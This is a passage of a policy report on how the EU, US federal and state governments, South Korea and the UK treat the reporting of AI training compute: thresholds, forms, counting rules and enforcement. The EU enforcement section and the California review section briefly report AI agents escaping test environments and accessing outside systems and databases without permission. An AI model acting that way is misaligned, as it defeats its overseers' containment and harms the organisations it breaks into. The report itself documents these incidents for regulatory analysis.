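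The form sets the units and a minimum precision for each number, which Annex XI leaves open, and it requires training compute to be given in FLOP. The version for national authorities is much less useful because it requires only an order of magnitude, so a model just over the threshold and one with nine times as much compute would both be reported as 10^25. The form also does not explain whether a company should round 9.6×10^24 FLOP up to 10^25.

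The form has enough fields for the AI Office to attempt a check of a company's compute figure. The run in the previous section used 30,000 H100s for 82 days, or 2.46 million chip-days, which the company may round to 2 million. An official who multiplied the rounded figure by the H100's peak speed and 40 per cent utilisation would get 6.8×10^25 FLOP, about a fifth less than the true 8.4×10^25. The official would have to find the utilisation in the company's description of its method, because the form has no field for it.

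Checking the compute figure from the model's size also has problems. The AI Office sees the total number of parameters and the amount of training data, both to two significant figures. But the form has no field for the number of passes through the data, or for active parameters, which an official would need for a mixture-of-experts model such as EngGPT2. A company might mention these details in its descriptions of the architecture and training process, but the recommended length for the architecture description is only 20 words.

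The form is a word-processor document with boxes to fill in. It has most of the definitions that a machine-readable format for reporting only the total would need, and converting it would be a fairly small job. The harder problem is that each company describes its own method "in the absence of a delegated act", so two signatories can fill in the form correctly and still count different things.

### From voluntary code to harmonised standard

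A company can meet the documentation duty in several ways, which offer different levels of legal protection. Article 53(4) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A code does not give a presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to assume the company was complying unless they could show otherwise. The AI Office may therefore still disagree that a signatory is complying.

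A harmonised standard does give that presumption for the duties it covers. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write one and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. For compute, a standard could specify the counting rule, the fields and the file structure. Companies could ignore it, but they would lose the presumption and have to convince the Commission that their own approach was adequate.

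If the standards organisations refuse the job, miss the deadline or produce something unsuitable, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. Following them also gives a company a presumption of conformity. A company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Most companies would probably find it easier to use the Commission's version, so common specifications could make a format nearly compulsory without a change to the Act.

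No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, and one for compute may take some time. Standards for AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", such as those used in hiring, arrived so late that legislators postponed the rules they were meant to support, by 16 months for those systems and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products.

A company that neither signs the code nor follows a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to sign the code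 or comply with its three chapters in another way.

A company that refuses to sign the code's transparency chapter must still record its computing resources, training time and energy use under Annex XI, but it has made no commitment to report chip-days or give figures to two significant digits. xAI is in this position because it signed only the safety chapter.

### A template that providers have to use

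The EU is stricter about training data. Article 53 requires providers, including those of open models, to publish a summary of the content they used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Companies can avoid the Model Documentation Form by not signing the code, but they must still use the template.

The AI Office published the template in July 2025. It is a six-page word-processor document with three sections, which cover general information about the provider and model, the sources of the data, and how the provider processed it. The sources section has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The summaries have to be public because they are meant to help copyright holders and other people exercise their rights.

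In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) examined how developers had used the template. In January 2026 they looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, although several of these companies had released or updated models since the duty began. A wider search found four summaries, mostly from smaller developers and open projects. They also included a document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model because it looked very similar to the template, though Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

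The researchers scored each document on 242 items, counting the provider's name and its contact details, for example, as separate items. Each item scored 1 if the information was sufficient, 0.5 if it was partly sufficient and 0 if it was missing or unusable, and the researchers gave more weight to the items they considered important. They skipped questions that did not apply to a model, but treated the template's optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who filled them in. They then averaged the scores across sections to give each document one grade for transparency, based on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and another for usefulness, based on how easy it was to obtain and understand.

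| Document | Transparency | Usefulness | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9%, A | 97.1%, A+ | Some irrelevant text |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0%, B+ | 71.1%, C+ | Referred readers to outside papers for its public data sources |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0%, B+ | 94.7%, A | No contact details for the company itself, no version information |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5%, B+ | 86.0%, B+ | One field missing, web page difficult to save |
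| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3%, D | 24.5%, F | Whole sections missing, vague answers |

The high grades show that a small team can fill in the template properly if it wants to. Bria's task was easy because it trained only on licensed data, which requires little disclosure. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 resembles the template but isn't much use. For example, to a question about whether it used certain data, Microsoft answered that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

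Five documents are far too few to predict how the industry will behave, and the developers who published early were presumably the most willing. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, which is less reliable than having two people score it independently. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer left out a dataset.

The missing summaries are probably the more important result. By January 2026, the duty to use the template had applied to new models for five months and had produced four labelled summaries, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the template required.

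Blankvoort and colleagues also found that developers filled in the same template quite differently, largely because so many of its fields ask for prose. The researchers had trouble finding the summaries too, since the AI Office had not set up a common place for them. The compute fields in the Model Documentation Form should be easier to compare because most are numbers with fixed units, but the descriptions of method are free text and would vary in the same way.

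### What the Digital Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XI unchanged. It kept the 10^25 threshold, the notification duty, the compute and energy records, the training-data template and the Commission's unused power under Article 53(5).

The Omnibus removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to approve a code of practice through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. According to a recital, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. For compute reporting, the change rules out one possible way of giving the Model Documentation Form a stronger legal status.

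Elsewhere, the Omnibus dropped a compulsory template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. But it also gave national bodies that protect fundamental rights access to certain documentation in a "machine-readable format". The Commission is still preparing a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that using this template will be compulsory and that the Commission plans to turn it into an automated tool. The EU is clearly willing to prescribe forms and even file formats in this law, but it hasn't done so for compute.

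### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to fix problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office has sole authority over these rules, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), so companies do not face 27 national regulators that might count computing power differently.

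A provider can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, which should discourage companies from inventing a compute total. Punishing a company for choosing a favourable counting method would be much harder, because the Commission's annex is not binding and allows a 30 per cent margin of error.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond in writing. An annex sets requirements for the format and length of that response, but the Commission has not yet prescribed a format for the compute figures a provider might be defending.

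The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

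Some of the requests may have concerned the training-data template. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that one group of requests went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary. If this is right, the Commission began pursuing missing summaries within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Other coverage does not confirm the report.

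The AI Office has since concentrated on safety incidents. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU and what the companies had changed, Uuk reports.

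Public accounts of these requests mention neither training compute nor any fine, though the AI Office has not published the full questions and may well have asked about compute. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other campaign groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties if the answers are inadequate. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

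## What has the US federal government tried to require?

In early 2024 the US government surveyed AI companies about their most powerful models, and that September it proposed requiring quarterly reports from them. President Trump revoked the executive order behind both efforts in January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. American developers now have no general federal duty to report training compute. The current administration prefers voluntary reviews, while several bills in Congress would create a federal regulator for frontier AI.

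### The 2023 order and the first survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can create duties for companies only where a law already gives the president that power. Biden based the order's reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports and records from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

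The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The companies had to tell the government about:

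- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, the threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. The order required a compute figure for clusters but used training compute only to decide which models it covered. A description of "training activities" might well include total training compute, but the order didn't explicitly require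 it.

The order also defined a floating-point operation oddly, as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value, so on a literal reading companies would have had to count a lot of copying as well as arithmetic, which none of the standard counting methods does. More sensibly, the order counted operations on whole numbers too, so a developer could not have reduced its total by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

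Within Commerce, the job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls and surveys defence suppliers. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By September it had initial answers from major AI developers and computing providers, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. BIS keeps answers to its industry surveys confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies gave compute totals or how they calculated them.

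### What the September 2024 rule would have required

BIS described the survey as a pilot when it announced a permanent system in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The full proposal appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024). It covered American companies and individuals, including companies' foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they were doing either of two things or planned to within six months:

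- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

BIS planned a separate survey for the biological models with the lower threshold.

Each trigger would have covered some companies that the other missed. The 30,000 H100 chips in the earlier 82-day example have a combined peak speed of about 3×10^19 FLOP/s, well below the cluster threshold, but at 40 per cent utilisation they could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. A company with a cluster just above the threshold could finish the same run in about a month, but it would have had to notify BIS even if it used the chips only to serve customers.

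BIS changed the order's definition of a cluster by raising the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It also specified peak speed "without sparsity", which rules out the higher figures for calculations that skip zeros. However, it did not specify the precision of the numbers. A cluster of 60,000 H100s has a peak of 5.9×10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so it could have been above or below the threshold depending on which precision was used.

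The proposal counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so a company whose software counts the pair as one would have had to double its figure for a training run. It also defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

The proposal was less clear about what counts as a single training run, which it defined as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8.4×10^25 FLOP, then spends 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning. The company has to notify BIS if the two stages are one run, because the total is 1.04×10^26, but not if they are two runs, because neither is large enough alone. The 2023 order had avoided this problem by counting all the computing used to train the model.

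BIS's definition also appears to leave out the computing power used to generate synthetic data, because a model generating data isn't learning from data at the time. A company ten times Fennimore's size would have used 9.6×10^25 FLOP for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and another 0.9×10^25 to generate synthetic data. Without the synthetic data, its total would stay under 10^26. The European Commission's annex would count the computing power used to generate that data unless the data was public. BIS's proposal also had no rule on recomputation, no preferred method of estimation and no margin of error.

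### A fixed calendar and an unwritten questionnaire

Under the proposal, companies would have emailed their notifications on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The April notice would have covered everything planned up to 15 October, so a company planning a large training run for September would have had to include it.

BIS would then have sent the company a list of questions, with 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any requests for clarification. Once a company had reported an activity, it would have had to report every quarter, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new, until it had sent seven such confirmations in a row.

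| Part of the system | What the proposed rule fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations for a run, 10^20 per second for a cluster | Later updates; a separate survey for biological models |
| Counting rule | A multiplication plus an addition is two operations; fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are training | What makes up one run; recomputation; estimation method; margin of error |
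| First notice | Quarterly email identifying current and planned activities | Fields and units |
| Detailed answers | Four broad topics and a 30-day deadline | The actual questions |
| File format | Nothing | Instructions that BIS would send after each first notice |
| Confidentiality | Protection under the Defense Production Act | How BIS would collect and store the data, on which it asked for comments |

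The four topics were the three in the order's list for developers and a general category for other information about safety, reliability and national security. They still didn't explicitly include a compute total, although BIS could have asked for one because the list was only a minimum. The first email didn't need a total either, and a company could apparently have written only that it planned a training run above 10^26 operations in September, with no further detail until it received the questions.

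BIS had a filing schedule but no form, which is nearly the reverse of the European approach. The EU has a form with a compute field, but most companies submit it only when an official asks.

BIS normally left the questions for later. Alan Estevez, then head of the bureau, said the new system would build on its long history of surveying the defence industry. BIS writes a new questionnaire for each industry it studies, under a general approval from the White House budget office. A company can't be penalised for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks the office's approval, and BIS intended to use its existing approval for the new system, so it could have changed the questions from quarter to quarter without writing a new rule.

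That flexibility would have been useful in a field where methods change every few months. But a developer that doesn't know the questions in advance may not keep the right records. If BIS had asked for utilisation by training stage, for example, a company whose software had never logged it would have had 30 days to reconstruct the figure. BIS would also have had trouble tracking trends if it changed the wording of its questions or sent different questions to different companies.

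Email was a rather primitive way for BIS to collect the reports, since it had better tools. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) lists another BIS proposal from the same period, which would have required companies to file chemical weapons declarations through a web-based data entry system. BIS could presumably have built a similar system for AI if the reports had continued.

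The AI reporting system was small enough to run by email. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all existing models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time. An official could read 15 sets of answers without software, though comparing them over several years would be tedious.

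The legal basis was perhaps a bigger weakness. BIS devoted much of its proposal to explaining why information about commercial AI models concerned the defence industry. It argued that military suppliers would need models that were available, reliable and secure from attack, and that the government had to prepare for adversaries using them. These arguments are reasonable, but a law about industrial supply is an awkward basis for a general safety regime. Companies and trade associations also raised objections during the comment period, which closed on 11 October 2024.

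### Foreign customers of cloud companies

The September proposal would not have covered a foreign developer that trained its models from abroad on rented American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had addressed that case in a January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which would have made cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The bureau compared this to the "know your customer" checks in other industries. Providers would have had a year after the final rule to set up their identification programmes, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

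The proposal would also have required cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell American cloud services, to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks. The 2023 order, which called for this part of the proposal, required each report to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, and let the Commerce Secretary ask for more information.

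The order's provisional test for such a model required training to take more than 10^26 operations and to happen on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. A customer that split a run between two data centres might have escaped the test, however much computing it used in total.

Having the cloud provider report is attractive because the provider does not share the developer's reasons for understating the figure. But its billing records show only how many chips a customer rented and for how long, not the number of parameters or training tokens. The provider also may not know the utilisation, or even whether the customer was training a model or running one. From billing records alone, it could calculate an upper limit by assuming the chips ran at peak speed. In the 82-day example, that limit would be two and a half times the true figure.

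### What became of the two proposals

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *House Document 119-33* officially records the revocation. This removed the instructions to collect reports from developers and to require reports on foreign customers' training runs. The customer identity checks had a separate basis in Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed at the end of his first term.

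Revoking an order does not automatically withdraw the rules that agencies have proposed under it. Some secondary accounts have treated a final reporting rule as imminent. The confusion probably comes from the government's regulatory agenda, a periodic list of the rules each agency is working on. The autumn 2024 agenda listed both proposals under "Final Rule Stage", meaning that a final rule was the next planned step. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the reporting rule was still listed at that stage in the next edition, more than seven months after the revocation.

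A place on that list is weak evidence that a rule is coming. The same edition listed the formal cancellation of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation on exports of AI chips and models that had its own compute threshold. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. More than a year later, it was no longer enforcing the rule but had not formally removed it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

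The next agenda, the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, covers November 2025 to October 2026. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists neither AI proposal among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. The summary covers only rules that affect trade, so the omission doesn't prove that Commerce has dropped them. Commerce appears not to have finalized or formally withdrawn either proposal. In practice both are dormant, and BIS would need a new justification for the parts that rested on the revoked order.

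Even without that order, a president could use the Defense Production Act to require another survey, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. BIS took less than three months to send out the first one.

### A voluntary review based on cyber ability

The Trump administration addressed frontier models again in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order lets companies volunteer to have the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline had a 90-day period and that the order explicitly prohibits any licensing or preclearance requirement.

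The review applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies by their cyber capabilities, using a classified set of tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term. The order gave the agencies until 1 August to define it and to set up the voluntary framework.

Testing for ability can catch capable models that counting operations would miss. If Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish is right that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the 2023 threshold would not have covered them, however good they were at finding security flaws. But a classified test needs a working model, so the agencies will learn about a new model much later than BIS would have under its six-month look-ahead.

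The framework is also a poor source of comparable data on the industry. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines covered models too narrowly. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and these could lead to questions about compute. But the companies have no duty to answer in a common form. The administration has used compulsion at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

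### The bills in Congress

Congress could create a reporting duty that does not depend on an executive order, but it has been slow to act. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Some bills concern what models can do rather than the computing power used to train them. One from June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

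The FRONTIER Act is broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced it in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports, risk-management frameworks and model cards, which are short documents describing a model. A model card would be a natural place to report compute if the law or a regulator required it. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules.

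Trahan has since produced a revised version, and two stronger proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None was law in early December 2026.

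The published summaries focus on audits, evaluations and approvals. They leave open whether a developer would have to report a compute total, who would write the counting rule, and whether the new regulator could require a particular form. These details would matter more under some bills than others. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator with the power to approve releases could in principle refuse to consider an application until the developer had filled in every field. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators working inside a company might be able to read the training logs themselves, and would have less need for a form. A law based mainly on audits and public documents would depend more on a common format, because officials would be comparing documents that each company had written itself.

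The original FRONTIER Act might have given developers a single set of national requirements. According to Transformer, none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to satisfy both a new federal regulator and the states that already use compute thresholds.

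## Do US states and other countries ask for the same figures?

California and New York both set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, but neither requires companies to disclose the compute total. Illinois has copied most of their approach. South Korea uses the same threshold and plans to make companies submit safety results to the government, though it was still drafting the detailed rules in August 2026. The UK has no threshold and no reporting duty. For now, of these jurisdictions, only the EU clearly expects developers to report a compute figure.

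### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Its predecessor, SB 1047, also had a compute threshold, as Pistillo and colleagues note, but the governor vetoed it.

Under SB 53, the total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". The 2024 federal proposal left unclear whether a company had to add its pre-training and reinforcement learning together. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold.

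SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the company ten times Fennimore's size could reasonably leave it out and stay just under the threshold, as it could have under the federal proposal. SB 53 also has no rule on recomputation and no margin of error. Casper and colleagues would have the company file an itemised account, which would at least show which choices it had made.

A company that modifies someone else's frontier model using little computing power of its own is probably not covered. Suppose a small firm takes an open model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^24. The result is a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, and the firm has used only a small fraction of it.

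Most of the law's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, reported in October 2025 that outside analysts estimated only a few models were above the compute threshold.

### What California gets to see

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the company's web address, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which broadly means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1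 billion of damage. The required contents do not include training compute, training time or energy use.

Large frontier developers also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. The closest thing in SB 53 to a reporting format is a list of four fields for an incident report, including the date and whether the incident involved internal use. The risk summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

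The state therefore has no routine way to learn how a company calculated its total, or whether it calculated one. A large developer that fails to publish a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but the Attorney General would first have to discover that the model was over the threshold. An employee might reveal this, since SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report violations.

A reader can't infer from a transparency report that the model passed 10^26. A developer can include the required items in the system card or model card it would publish anyway, and companies publish such cards for smaller models too. If Anthropic's account of its 2026 models is right, SB 53 didn't require transparency reports for most of them.

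The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings. SB 53 standardises the list of topics, but each company chooses how to present them.

### The first year, and the first review

*Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. In the year after the law passed, several hypothetical risks became documented problems, as models exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

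The study recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover. They argue that the state's early choices will shape how it manages risk for years, and that these choices matter elsewhere because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. They also hope the federal government will learn from California's experience.

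Apart from deciding who is covered, these priorities mostly don't depend on knowing a model's compute total. The study may well influence how officials carry out the law. One of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, which must submit them.

California has a formal opportunity to revisit its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider:

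- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company or model is covered.

Compute does well on the second of these and badly on the last. Revenue is easier for outsiders to check, at least for listed companies, but it reveals very little about a particular model. The department could recommend a fuller counting rule that covers synthetic data and recomputation. But its review concerns definitions, so a duty to report the total would be a separate matter.

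The department can't make any of these changes itself. Legislators removed a power to change the definition by regulation and replaced it with the yearly recommendations, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### New York has a form it could use

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started with a different definition. The 2025 bill on the New York State Senate website covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, however little compute the distillation took. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law also identified large developers by their spending on compute.

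The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced these provisions with California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Removing the cost test matters little, because a model had to exceed both the compute and cost limits, and a developer could have avoided the first part of the definition by staying under either one. The loss of the distillation clause matters more. A developer could now distil a 3×10^26 FLOP model into one trained with 6×10^24 FLOP, and the smaller model would probably fall outside the definition.

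New York requires developers to publish the same seven items as California does, none of which is compute. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

New York, unlike California, also has a compulsory form. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the new office decides what the form looks like and how companies submit it. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and it can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing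 to file or to correct false information.

The statement must contain any other information the office requires. The office can also write regulations, and the act lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could probably add a compute field without a new law.

The form would need some changes first. It describes a company rather than a model, and renewing it every two years is far too infrequent for developers that release several models a year, unless each new model counts as a material change. The office would also have to complete the counting rule, because New York's has the same gaps as California's. The threshold needs attention too, because the bill's official text prints it as "10º26", which a computer program may misread.

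Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 with definitions and thresholds close to those of the other two state laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It is also the first US state AI law to require covered companies to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance. Wilson Sonsini reports that most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. An auditor would have a reason to ask which of a company's models are over the threshold, and might be the first outsider to see the company's calculation of training compute.

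### South Korea requires a submission

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The decree sets a threshold for "high-performance AI" of at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Article 32 of the Act imposes safety duties for these systems. A separate category, "high-impact AI", depends on how people use a system, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system could belong to both.

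Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* contrasts this technical threshold with the EU's focus on applications. The contrast is only partly right, because the EU also uses a compute threshold for general-purpose models. The article reports that Korea's rule would cover only a very limited set of advanced models.

Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft decree applies the safety duties only to systems that pass 10^26 and meet further criteria. The draft's wording also differs from that of the American laws in ways that could affect the total. The word "cumulative" suggests that later fine-tuning counts, but the phrase "used for learning" may exclude computation that generates synthetic data. The draft also applies the threshold to an AI system, so the developer of a product that combines several models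 might have to add up the compute used to train each one.

Unlike the American states, South Korea planned from the start for covered developers to submit information about their safety measures to the government. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice specifying the systems for which developers must take safety measures throughout the lifecycle and "submit results". Those results might include a compute total, since the ministry needs a way to tell which systems are covered, but the threshold alone doesn't require developers to report one.

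The notice on how to carry out the safety duty was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect. That day, in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the software trade group BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the government had finished revising the Act. The delay has probably done companies little harm so far. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines.

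### The UK and the G7 rely on cooperation

The British government tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, but companies take part voluntarily. In October 2026 the institute set out plans to develop technical best practice with industry, which could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). The institute can presumably ask a company how much compute it used to train a model, but the company doesn't have to answer.

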